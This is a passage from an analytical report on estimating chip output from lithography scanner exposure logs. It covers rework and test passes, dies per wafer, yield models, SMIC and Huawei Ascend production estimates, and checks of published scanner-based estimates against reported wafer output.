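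Without correction, both logs would give 12,500 wafers. The mature fab's true output is 8 percent lower and the ramping fab's is 40 percent lower. An analyst who applied the mature fab's rates to the ramping fab would overestimate its output by about 53 percent. Most of that difference comes from t, because raising the rework share from 2 to 10 percent removes only about 7 percent of the product passes.

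For a mature fab, the uncertainty is tolerable. If t is between 3 and 8 percent and r is between 1 and 5 percent, the log contains between 876,000 and 960,000 product passes, about 5 percent either side of the middle. This error is smaller than the one from not knowing how many passes a wafer needs. For a ramping fab, a range of 15 to 50 percent for t and 5 to 20 percent for r seems reasonable, which gives between 417,000 and 810,000 product passes, almost a factor of two apart. The estimate is even less reliable for a new fab's first months. The 2005 ITRS target was 3.5 months from the arrival of the first machine to the first complete wafer, and nearly every pass early in that period is a test.

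The rates can also differ between scanners in the same fab. Suppose a wafer needs 20 EUV passes and 55 DUV passes, and the fab repeats 5 percent of the EUV passes and 1 percent of the DUV passes. The average repeat rate is about 2 percent. Applying that average to a log from only the EUV scanners would overestimate the number of wafers by about 3 percent.

With a log that identifies every wafer and mask, an inspector could count repeat passes instead of assuming r. The log would also show most of t, as long as the fab labels its test and development lots honestly. A fab that wants to hide production would have a reason to mislabel them, and a larger allowance for rework and testing would let it hide more.

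## How many working chips does a finished wafer yield?

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 63 of the largest AI dies or 640 phone processors. Around nine in ten of the phone processors work. For the large dies, the share is perhaps a third to a little over half, depending on the fab, and some reports about SMIC give figures as low as a fifth. A working AI die also needs memory and packaging to become an accelerator, and scanner records don't cover either.

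### Dies per wafer

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some of the wafer's edge is wasted. The standard formula subtracts an estimate of that waste:

*dies per wafer = wafer area ÷ die area − wafer circumference ÷ die diagonal*

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,700 mm² and a circumference of 942 mm. The die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 mm², and a square of that area has a diagonal of 40.3 mm. The formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies. For a 100 mm² phone processor, the formula gives 707 − 67, or 640. Edge losses take up 27 percent of the wafer for the large die and 9 percent for the small one.

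The result is an approximation, and it is less accurate for large dies. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several versions of the formula with exact counts and found that they need adjusted coefficients to be accurate. For oblong dies, he found that the mean of width and height is the best measure of die size.

If you know the die's shape, you can count dies on a drawn grid instead of using the formula. Suppose the 814 mm² die is 26 mm wide, the maximum field width, and 31.3 mm long. With a 3 mm margin at the wafer's edge, 67 dies fit, in rows of 3, 7, 9, 9, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 3. That is 6 percent more than the formula gives. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses 58,608 mm² of H100 silicon per wafer, or 72 dies, which looks too high.

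A log of fields gives a ceiling on the same number by another route:

*dies per wafer ≤ fields per wafer × dies per field*

A standard field covers 858 mm², as *CATCH* (2025) notes, so it holds only one 814 mm² die. If each pass prints 96 fields, the wafer can hold at most 96 of these dies. A field can hold eight phone processors of 7.7 by 13 mm, so the wafer can hold at most 768 of them.

These ceilings are 52 and 20 percent above what the formula gives, mainly because they include fields that hang over the wafer's edge. If the log records each field's position, an inspector can exclude the incomplete fields. When each die fills its field, the number of remaining fields equals the number of whole dies. This method would undercount phone processors, because a field that hangs over the edge can still contain a few whole chips.

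### From defects to yield

A single particle or printing flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die. Fabs measure how common such flaws are by defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying it by the die's area gives the average number of defects per die. If defects land independently and at random, the share of dies with none follows from the Poisson distribution:

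*die yield = e^(−defect density × die area)*

In 2023, Patel and colleagues reported a defect density of about 0.14 per cm² for SMIC's 7 nm process, based on "a few soft remarks" from sources in China. They put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half that. At 0.14 per cm², the 8.14 cm² die has 1.14 defects on average and a yield of 32 percent. At 0.07 per cm², the yield is 57 percent. With 63 dies per wafer, that is 20 good dies at SMIC and 36 at TSMC. The phone processor yields 87 percent at the higher density and 93 percent at the lower one.

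Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put five defects on one die and none on its neighbours, so the same average leaves more dies untouched than the Poisson formula predicts. For this reason, *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers the negative binomial formula:

*die yield = (1 + defect density × die area ÷ α)^(−α)*

A small value of the parameter α means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) cites an α of 10 and a defect density of 0.09 for 7 nm, which would give the large die a yield of 49 percent. The table compares the formulas, using an assumed α of 2 for strong clustering.

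| Die and defect density | Poisson | Clustered, α = 10 | Clustered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 814 mm², 0.14 per cm² | 32% | 34% | 41% |
| 814 mm², 0.07 per cm² | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| 100 mm², 0.14 per cm² | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 100 mm², 0.07 per cm² | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The choice of formula matters less than the defect density, which nobody outside the fab knows well. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a range of values for both the defect density and α in each process to calculate the probability of getting at least a certain number of chips. An inspector could use the same method.

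Both formulas leave out dies that have no defect but still fail. For example, films are often less even near the wafer's edge, which can make whole groups of dies there fail. Other dies work but run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues call the share of dies that pass speed and power tests parametric yield, and consider it the more important unknown at SMIC. Chip designers can raise parametric yield by loosening the tests and accepting more variation between chips.

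### What analysts say about SMIC and TSMC

Most public yield estimates for large AI dies are for SMIC, and most of those are for Huawei's Ascend 910 series accelerators. The 910B has one large die and the 910C has two.

Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cites a *Financial Times* report from early 2025 that the 910C's yield had risen to nearly 40 percent and that Huawei was aiming for 60. Mizuho, a bank, estimated about 30 percent for the Ascend 910 series in the same year, according to Wccftech. Morgan Stanley also estimates 30 percent for the 910B and expects 70 percent by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubts a reported 20 percent yield for the 910B, because a yield that low would make no financial sense and the reporter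 may have misunderstood what the figure measured.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the 910C's dies are about 665 mm² each. With that area, the Poisson formula gives the defect density implied by each yield. The table assumes that the yields are per die and that the 910B uses the same die.

| Source | Chip | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, a report it doubts | 910B | 20% | 0.24 |
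| Wccftech, from Mizuho | 910 series, 2025 | about 30% | 0.18 |
| Wccftech, from Morgan Stanley | 910B, 2025 | 30% | 0.18 |
| Tsai and Li, from the *Financial Times* | 910C, early 2025 | nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| Tsai and Li, Huawei's target | 910C | 60% | 0.08 |
| Wccftech, Morgan Stanley's forecast | 910B, 2027 | 70% | 0.05 |

The *Financial Times* figure matches the 0.14 that Patel and colleagues heard in 2023. The match would be encouraging if we knew the sources were independent, but both are anonymous. If both figures are right, SMIC's defect density barely improved in over a year, which is odd for a young process.

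A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², so the estimates for current production range from 16 to 32 good dies per wafer. Other reports point to the low end. Tom's Hardware cites Bloomberg's figure of roughly 20 percent for the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer. The American Enterprise Institute writes that yields on SMIC's 5 nm process are as low as 20 percent, though it doesn't give a die size. In an Epoch AI example, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip yields 70 percent, which implies 0.26 defects per cm² and a yield of only 12 percent for an 800 mm² die. The 70 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's process, but the example shows that a process with a good yield on phone chips can still have a low yield on large dies.

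There is less evidence for TSMC. Tsai and Li's headline calls 60 percent the industry standard. A 665 mm² die would yield a similar 63 percent at 0.07 defects per cm², but neither figure comes from TSMC.

Analysts sometimes use a yield that doesn't match their own defect density. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield could support over 10 million H100-size dies a year, and the formula for dies per wafer gives 11.3 million at that yield. But a 50 percent yield on an 814 mm² die requires a defect density of 0.085 per cm². At the 0.14 per cm² in the same article, the total is 7.3 million.

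### Chips with some blocks switched off

The formulas count only defect-free dies, but chip designers also sell many dies with defects. A large AI chip repeats the same computing block dozens of times, so a designer can include spare blocks and switch off the faulty ones after testing. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) examines GPUs with 12 of these blocks disabled and calls it impractical to require every chip to be defect-free.

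*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* assumes 0.1 defects per cm², or about 59 defects across a wafer's 72 H100 dies. If each defect disables only the block it hits, the wafer loses at most 361 mm², or 0.6 percent of its chip area. Under the Poisson formula, which treats any defect as ruining the whole die, the same defect density would spoil 56 percent of the dies.

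The true loss is somewhere between the two, because some parts of a chip have no spare. Suppose half of the die's area consists of blocks that the designer can switch off, with enough spares to cover every defect that lands there. The yield is then the chance that the other half has no defects, which is the same yield that halving the defect density would give without spares. For the 814 mm² die, it rises from 32 to 57 percent at 0.14 defects per cm², and from 57 to 75 percent at 0.07.

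This may explain some of the disagreement about SMIC's yield. A die with too many faulty blocks for the flagship product might still work as a cheaper one, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Cambricon could sell some of its failed dies this way. One source may count such a die as good and another as a failure. An inspector comparing a fab's yield with a declared number of chips would need to know which products the number includes.

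### From dies to accelerators

Many AI accelerators contain more than one large die. Nvidia's Blackwell has two, and so do Huawei's 910C and its successor, the Ascend 950. Packaging has its own yield, which Epoch AI assumes to be 80 percent for Huawei. If SMIC finishes 10,000 wafers of 910C dies at 0.14 defects per cm², it gets about 315,000 good dies. These make 158,000 pairs, which yield 126,000 working packages at Epoch AI's 80 percent.

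For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 to about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. A wafer holds 143 of the smaller dies, and 57 percent of them would work at the same defect density. The same 10,000 wafers would then make about 327,000 packages, 2.6 times as many, an increase that could not be detected from scanner passes alone.

An assembler who places dies side by side can test them first and use only the good ones. Stacking can lower the yield if the dies are bonded without that test, because one bad die ruins the stack. Huawei plans to bond two logic dies on top of each other. Epoch AI calculates that if neither die's quality is known beforehand, half of the stacks would work for Huawei's phone chip with a 70 percent yield, but only about 1 percent would work for 800 mm² dies.

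Some dies in finished accelerators come from another country's fabs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. It puts Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 accelerators, 653,000 of them 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the rest had one die each, that output required about 1.46 million dies before packaging losses, or half of the TSMC stockpile. The American Enterprise Institute also concludes that most of the Ascend accelerators shipped in 2025 used stockpiled TSMC wafers, which would not appear in even a perfect record of SMIC's exposures.

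Conversely, good dies can sit in storage for lack of memory. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that China had 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that its own memory industry would add only about 2 million in 2026. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would have to wait for memory. For 2026, they forecast that Huawei could make up to about 300,000 910Cs without foreign HBM, and more than 5 million if memory supply were not a constraint.

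Huawei found a partial way around the HBM shortage. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, half of them a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory than HBM. Most of the others rely on stockpiled, smuggled or Chinese-made HBM. The forecast of 300,000 covered only one of these sources, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But using that forecast to convert SMIC's dies into accelerators would have given a figure that was far too low.

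It is also unclear whether memory is still the tightest limit. Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck, while *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) emphasises the shortage of 7 nm-class manufacturing. If manufacturing is the tighter limit, designers will probably package nearly every good die, and SMIC's exposures will track China's accelerator output closely. If memory is, an exposure log gives only an upper bound on that output.

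The units are unclear here too. The American Enterprise Institute gives Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies. At two dies per package, that would make at most 800,000 accelerators, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Leftover TSMC dies could account for some of the difference, or the target may count something other than individual dies.

Chip estimates also need to account for delays. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a wafer and the finished accelerator, but stockpiling can extend this to years.

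### Yield against the layer count

For large dies, yield is a much bigger source of error than the number of passes per wafer. The table shows how much the estimate of good dies changes when each input moves from the plausible value that gives fewer good dies to the one that gives more, with the other inputs fixed.

| Input | Range | Change in the number of good dies |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per N5 wafer | 81 to 70 | 16% |
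| Dies per wafer, 814 mm² | 63 to 67 | 6% |
| Yield, 814 mm² die, 0.14 to 0.07 defects per cm² | 32% to 57% | 77% |
| Yield, 665 mm² die at SMIC, published estimates | 20% to 40% | 100% |
| Yield, 100 mm² die, 0.14 to 0.07 defects per cm² | 87% to 93% | 7% |

For a phone processor, the layer count is a larger problem than yield. An inspector could therefore estimate a fab's phone-chip output fairly well without its yield data, but would need the fab's test results to do the same for AI chips. Without those results, the safest figure is the number of large dies the fab printed, which sets an upper limit on working dies and is known to within several percent once the wafer count is settled.

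## How have published estimates based on lithography compared with reported output?

Analysts have published at least four estimates that connect scanners to wafers or chips, two for EUV and two for Chinese fabs without it. In consistent units, the estimate for the world's EUV scanners is within about a third of reported output. The Chinese estimates range from 40 percent below reported output to more than 20 times as high, depending on the estimate and on which report is right.

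### The world's EUV scanners in 2022

At a 2023 conference, ASML showed how many wafers its EUV scanners had exposed since 2019. Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, used the data to estimate how many wafers an average scanner exposed per day. ASML gave totals for only some quarters, so he fitted a curve through the five available points to estimate the missing ones. He then divided each quarter's new exposures by the average number of scanners and by 90 days. The estimate passed 1,000 wafers a day in a couple of quarters and fell to 904 at the end of 2022, which is less than 40 an hour.

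The fall may not be real. Chen's curve was a quartic polynomial, which has five coefficients and so passes exactly through any five points, leaving no data to test it against. Such curves are least reliable at their ends, where the 904 comes from. The level is still about right, since the fleet average for all of 2022, also from ASML's data, was roughly 340,000 exposures per scanner, or 930 a day.

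ASML reports the number of "wafers" its scanners process, and the press has repeated the word, but ASML must be counting exposure passes. Chen considers the possibility that it counts each wafer once, however many EUV layers the wafer has. A scanner that handled 904 wafers a day at 15 layers each would then make 13,560 passes a day, but the fastest production model of the time, the NXE:3600D, could make only 3,840. Even at five passes per wafer, the typical number for DRAM, the scanner would need to make 4,520. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports that EUV scanners processed 2.5 million wafers in 2019. Counted as passes, that would be about 625,000 wafers at the four passes per wafer of TSMC's N7+.

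Chen suggested that the daily figure might be so low because scanners were idle or in maintenance, although the industry had reported uptime above 90 percent, or because fabs used doses above 100 mJ/cm². He then built three scenarios that divide scanner time between production, research and idling. In the scenario he matched to reported output, scanners spend 5.3 percent of their time on production, 28 percent on research and 67 percent idle. They make about 247,000 wafers a month, each with 57 EUV exposures. He suggests that the 57 might consist of four exposures for each of 14 layers and one for a fifteenth.

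This scenario is inconsistent. At 57 passes each, 247,000 wafers need 14.1 million passes a month. ASML had shipped 163 scanners by the end of September 2022 and 181 by the end of December, an average of 172, so each would have to make about 2,700 passes a day. That is 95 percent of what a scanner can do at the 120 wafers an hour Chen assumes, which leaves little room for idling.

The likely cause is a mix-up between months and quarters. At 904 passes a day each, 172 scanners make 14.0 million passes in 90 days. Chen's third scenario, with 420,000 wafers at 33 exposures each, also comes to about 14 million, so he seems to have divided a quarter's passes by a month's wafers. Dividing a month's passes by a month's wafers gives 19 exposures per wafer instead of 57, which would not require fabs to expose most EUV layers four times.

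The output calculation is then simple:

*172 scanners × 904 passes × 30 days ÷ 14 passes per wafer = 333,000 wafers a month*

Chen cites a March 2022 report that TSMC made up to 150,000 wafers a month, presumably on its EUV processes. He assumes that TSMC accounts for 60 percent of world output, which implies a total of 250,000 wafers a month. The lithography calculation gives a figure a third higher.

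Passes that don't go into advanced logic chips can explain the difference. At 14 passes each, 250,000 wafers need 3.5 million of the month's 4.7 million passes. If memory makers also ran 100,000 DRAM wafers at five passes each, they would use another 0.5 million. The remaining 0.7 million, or 14 percent, could plausibly have gone to development, test wafers and rework.

However, the agreement depends on the number of EUV layers assumed per wafer. SemiWiki's summary of a 2022 ASML presentation gives 10 or more layers for a typical 5 nm foundry process and about 20 for 3 nm. Dividing by 10 gives 466,000 wafers, and dividing by 20 gives 233,000. The reported figure is also uncertain because it relies on Chen's 60 percent.

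Reported output therefore doesn't require two-thirds of the fleet to be idle, but Chen was right that the average scanner was slow. It made 904 passes a day, 24 percent of the NXE:3600D's rating. Some scanners were probably not yet working, since Patel says that ASML takes each machine apart for shipping and that rebuilding and testing it at the fab takes many months. Leaving out the 31 scanners shipped in the second half of 2022 raises the average to about 1,040 passes a day, still only 27 percent of the rating. Older machines, high doses and gaps in the wafer supply must account for the rest of the shortfall.

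### A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips

Patel's estimate from March 2026 runs in the other direction, from chips to scanners. He starts with one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin, the generation of Nvidia AI chips due in late 2026, and says how many wafers it takes. He gives the number of EUV passes per wafer only for 3 nm, along with a total of roughly 2 million passes. Published layer counts for the other two types of wafer reproduce his total:

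| Wafers for one gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 at 3 nm | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 6,000 at 5 nm | 14 | 84,000 |
| 170,000 of DRAM | 5 | 850,000 |
| Total | | 2,034,000 |

At Patel's working rate of about 590,000 passes per scanner per year, the gigawatt needs 3.4 scanners running for a year, which he rounds to 3.5.

The total depends almost as much on the memory as on the logic. One more pass on each DRAM wafer adds 170,000 passes, about as many as three more passes on each 3 nm wafer. The total ranges from 1.8 million passes and 3.0 scanners with the lowest published layer counts (19, 11 and 4) to 2.6 million passes and 4.5 scanners with the highest (25, 14 and 7).

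The assumed scanner speed affects the estimate more than the layer counts do. The same gigawatt would take six scanners at the 2022 fleet average of 340,000 passes a year, but just over one at the full rated speed of an NXE:3800E. Patel's figure is sensible for 2026, when fabs have faster machines than in 2022. But it can only be checked against the speed of the scanners, because no chipmaker has reported how many passes an AI data centre's chips took.

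The estimate also depends on the figure of 55,000 wafers, and Patel does not say what yield he assumed. Nvidia's processors and network chips are also moving to 3 nm, so the wafers probably carry several kinds of chip. He makes no separate allowance for rework and test wafers, and adding them at the shares assumed earlier for a mature fab raises the total by 7 percent, to about 3.7 scanners.

Patel then applies the figure worldwide. He puts the present fleet at 250 to 300 EUV scanners and expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030. That makes about 700 by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year at 3.5 scanners per gigawatt. He notes that phones and PCs will need some of those scanners, and that he is ignoring improvements in scanner speed.

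His starting fleet of 300 scanners looks too small. ASML had shipped 181 by the end of 2022 and shipped another 48 in 2025, which would leave 71 for 2023 and 2024 together. That is low for a company that shipped 54 in 2022. A larger fleet would raise his estimate of 200 gigawatts, while finer processes would lower it. If future chips needed the same number of logic wafers but 28 EUV passes per wafer instead of 20, each gigawatt would take 4.2 scanners, and the 700 scanners would support 167 gigawatts.

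### SMIC's first 7 nm fab

The oldest of the Chinese estimates is from Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. They had heard that SMIC would install 15 advanced immersion scanners in its first 7 nm fab by the middle of 2024 and needed a few more quarters to reach full output. They thought it would be very easy for the fab to make 30,000 wafers a month. The calculation is:

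*15 scanners × 165 passes an hour × 720 hours ÷ 60 passes per wafer = 29,700 wafers a month*

The scanners would have to run for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. Immersion scanners reach about 85 percent of their rated output on their best days, and at that rate these scanners would produce 25,000 wafers a month.

The other two inputs are conservative, however. ASML claims 330 passes an hour for the newest version of this scanner. Patel and colleagues halved that to 165 because they thought the claim relied on a low dose and because SMIC had an older version. Doubling the dose doesn't quite halve a scanner's speed, so the real figure is probably higher. They also divided by all 60 passes instead of only the 40 or so critical ones.

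With 40 passes per wafer, the 15 scanners reach 30,000 wafers if they run 67 percent of the time. The estimate leaves out downtime but counts 20 extra passes, and these errors almost exactly cancel out, so it is reasonable for a mature fab but too high for one still learning the process. If the scanners run 85 percent of the time but only 64 percent of their passes go into products, as in the earlier ramping example, output is about 24,000 wafers.

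Patel and colleagues also mention Chinese rumours of 50,000 wafers a month from the same fab. They first thought this too high, then found it possible if SMIC cut the layers exposed on the best scanners to 50 and used doses closer to ASML's. That would require 2.5 million passes a month, or 231 an hour from each scanner running nonstop. With 15 percent downtime, each scanner would need to make 272 passes an hour, 82 percent of ASML's claimed maximum. That rate is physically possible, but almost everything would have to go well.

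### China's scanner purchases in 2024

The American Enterprise Institute estimated what one year of Chinese scanner purchases could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and China accounted for about 70 percent of its immersion sales, or about 90 scanners. Most of them can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The institute multiplied the lower speed by all 8,760 hours in a year to get a ceiling of 2.4 million passes per scanner.

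The institute concludes that the 90 scanners could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts. It doesn't show its calculation or state the period, but the ceiling is annual, so the wafer figure must be too. The institute gives 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, 40 of which need immersion scanners. The 90 scanners can make 216 million passes a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes each or 5.4 million at 40. That is 225,000 to 450,000 wafers a month.

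The calculation assumes that all 90 machines print only 7 nm wafers, but the institute writes that "SMIC and its peers" bought them. China's other foundries use immersion scanners for older chips, and its memory makers need them too. The calculation also leaves out scanners bought before 2024, so the maximum output of China's entire fleet of several hundred would be higher.

The institute uses the figure to argue that scanners won't limit Huawei's output. It is accurate enough for that purpose, though far off as an estimate of what China makes. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. At 16 to 32 good dies per wafer, it needs 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year, which is 2 to 4 percent of even the lower total of 2.7 million. The scanners would still suffice if the ceiling were ten times too high.

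### What Chinese fabs are reported to make

SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm output. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing unnamed sources, reported that China made fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), the country aims for 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that all three are monthly figures for 7 nm- and 5 nm-class processes.

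The same article cites a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC approached 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. In a September 2025 article on Huawei, Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, which they called conservative, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose sources believed SMIC was targeting 50,000 a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025.

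None of these higher figures measures output. One is a target, and the others are forecasts or models of capacity by SemiAnalysis, which also made the 30,000 estimate. SemiAnalysis probably bases its model partly on equipment purchases, so checking a scanner estimate against it would be close to checking the method against itself. Nikkei's figure is the only one described as current output, but it comes from anonymous sources.

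A fourth number comes from the bank UBS, and Tom's Hardware may have misread it. The article treats 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month as China's total capacity at 28 nm and finer, which would put 7 nm output well below that. But the quoted note describes "combined capacity expansion" of 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, which seem to be the amounts added each year. With a third year of similar size, they would total roughly the 150,000 to 160,000 that UBS expects China to target by the end of 2027. If they are yearly additions, the note doesn't show how many 7 nm wafers China makes now.

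Chip output gives a rough check on lithography-based estimates. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. With two dies in each accelerator and a packaging yield of 80 percent, that would require 1.5 million good dies, or 3,900 to 7,800 wafers a month at 16 to 32 good dies per wafer.

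Phones probably take more wafers. At 137 mm² per processor and a 70 percent yield, as in Epoch AI's example, a wafer gives about 320 good phone processors. If Huawei needs 50 million of them a year, which is only a guess, phones take about 13,000 wafers a month. Together, the two products need about 17,000 to 21,000 wafers a month.

This total is close to Nikkei's figure, but it excludes wafers for designers other than Huawei. Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity in July 2026, so the real total could easily be 30,000 wafers a month. A total of 50,000 is hard to account for. Wccftech calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would make 400,000 of the 910C, or 4.8 million a year, which is eight times Huawei's plan. Epoch AI expects memory to limit the number of accelerators, so some of the excess could be dies in storage, but probably not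 most of it.

SMIC's revenue offers a second check. It was $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. If an advanced wafer sells for $10,000, another assumption, 50,000 wafers a month would bring in $1.5 billion a quarter, or 47 percent of revenue, and 20,000 a month would bring in 19 percent. Chips for smartphones of all kinds accounted for 14.3 percent of revenue, equivalent to about 15,000 advanced wafers a month if SMIC made no other phone chips. That fits the guess of 13,000 for Huawei's phones and makes a much larger number unlikely, unless Huawei pays far less than $10,000 a wafer.

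Both checks fit 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month better than 50,000, but they don't rule out the higher figure. Neither check uses information about scanners.

### Why the ceiling is so far above the output

Most of the gap between the American Enterprise Institute's ceiling and reported output comes from which chips the scanners print. Making 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with 40 immersion passes each, takes 9.6 million passes a year, which four scanners can do at the institute's speed. Making 50,000 a month takes ten scanners. At half that speed, the two volumes need eight and 20 scanners. So 7 nm production needs at most about a fifth of the 90 scanners China bought in 2024, and China already had many others.

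Downtime and waste explain much less. The table starts with the ceiling at 40 passes per wafer and applies a pessimistic assumption at each step.

| Step | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 90 scanners at 2.4 million passes a year, 40 passes per wafer | 450,000 |
| Scanners run two-thirds of the time | 300,000 |
| 36 percent of passes go to test wafers, development and rework | 191,000 |
| Line yield is 90 percent, with bad wafers found only at the final test | 172,000 |
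| Reported output | below 20,000, or near 50,000 |

The estimate matches the reports only if 7 nm wafers account for just 12 to 29 percent of the remaining work. Die yield doesn't help reconcile the figures, because wafer counts include wafers with no working chips. The newer N+3 process needs slightly more passes than the previous one, but the difference is much too small to matter here.

The other scanners print older chips and memory, or nothing. SMIC runs many more wafers on older processes than on 7 nm, and *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries were filling their older lines in the first half of 2026, mainly with orders from Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, is adding capacity at 28 and 22 nm, and two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei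 and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, which need scanners long before they produce many wafers.

Making older chips may not keep the new scanners busy, however. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expected the company to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month during 2026. At the 12 immersion passes per wafer assumed earlier for 28 nm, that capacity would require 5.8 million passes a year, which fewer than three scanners could handle at the institute's speed. Memory makers and other foundries must be taking most of the 90 scanners, unless many are not yet in use.

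Some of SMIC's scanners may be idle because it lacks the other machines needed to make chips. Zhao told investors that SMIC had bought some key equipment early, before it could get the supporting equipment, and that the early purchases might not form production lines in 2026. He didn't say whether they included scanners, but a fab can't make chips with a scanner unless it also has machines to coat, etch and measure the wafers. Export controls on those machines can therefore limit output even when a fab has spare scanners.

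*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC, which it calls China's only 7 nm-class foundry, used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. According to The Standard, this rose to 97.3 percent in the third, so weak demand is not the explanation. These figures cover the whole company and probably leave out machines not yet on a working line, because chipmakers usually compare wafers made with the capacity of the lines they have. SMIC can therefore be nearly full and still have scanners in storage.

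### The estimates side by side

The table compares each estimate with the closest reported figure. A ratio above 1 means the estimate is higher. For Patel's estimate, the table uses the number of scanners a gigawatt would need at the average speed of ASML's fleet in 2022.

| Estimate | Result | Reported figure | Ratio | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World EUV fleet, Chen's version | 57 EUV passes per wafer | up to 14 at 5 nm | 4.1 | Probably a quarter's passes divided by a month's wafers |
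| World EUV fleet, recomputed | 333,000 wafers a month | about 250,000 | 1.3 | Passes for DRAM, development, tests and rework |
| Patel, one gigawatt of Rubin | 3.4 scanners for a year | 6.0 at the 2022 speed | 0.6 | Faster scanners assumed for 2026 |
| Patel and colleagues, SMIC's first 7 nm fab | 30,000 wafers a month | below 20,000 (Nikkei, all of China) | above 1.5 | No downtime, partly offset by too many passes per wafer |
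| The same | 30,000 wafers a month | 45,000 to 50,000 (SemiAnalysis, all of SMIC) | 0.6 to 0.7 | One fab compared with several |
| American Enterprise Institute, 90 scanners | 225,000 to 450,000 wafers a month | below 20,000 (Nikkei) | above 11 to above 22 | Scanners used for older chips and memory, downtime, and possibly missing supporting equipment |
| The same | 225,000 to 450,000 wafers a month | 45,000 to 50,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 4.5 to 10 | The same |

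## When can the same count mean different outputs?

When a fab makes several products, the same number of passes can mean very different outputs. One million EUV passes are enough for 50,000 wafers at 3 nm (20 passes each), about 71,000 at 5 nm (14 each), 200,000 DRAM wafers (five each), or a mix of the three. The pass count also doesn't show when the fab finished the wafers, whether another building did part of the work, or whether some scanners are missing from the log.

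### One equation for each type of scanner

Each type of scanner in the fab gives one equation:

*Nₛ = aₛ₁x₁ + aₛ₂x₂ + … + aₛₙxₙ*

Nₛ is the number of passes on scanners of type s, excluding those that add no output. Each x is the number of wafers of one product, and each a is the number of passes one wafer of that product takes on that type of scanner. The analyst reads N from the log, estimates the a's and solves for the x's.

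A leading-edge fab typically uses five types of scanner: EUV, immersion, and dry DUV at 193, 248 and 365 nm. The log therefore gives about five equations, one for each type, but the fab may run far more than five designs. Designs that take the same passes can be grouped as one unknown, but five equations still can't determine the output of more than five groups.

The examples below use five products and two types of scanner. The EUV figures and the 40 immersion passes at 7 nm are published estimates. The other immersion figures are assumptions, which for 3 nm and 5 nm are about half of the DUV passes.

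| Product | EUV passes per wafer | Immersion passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 20 | 25 |
| 5 nm logic | 14 | 30 |
| 7 nm logic without EUV | 0 | 40 |
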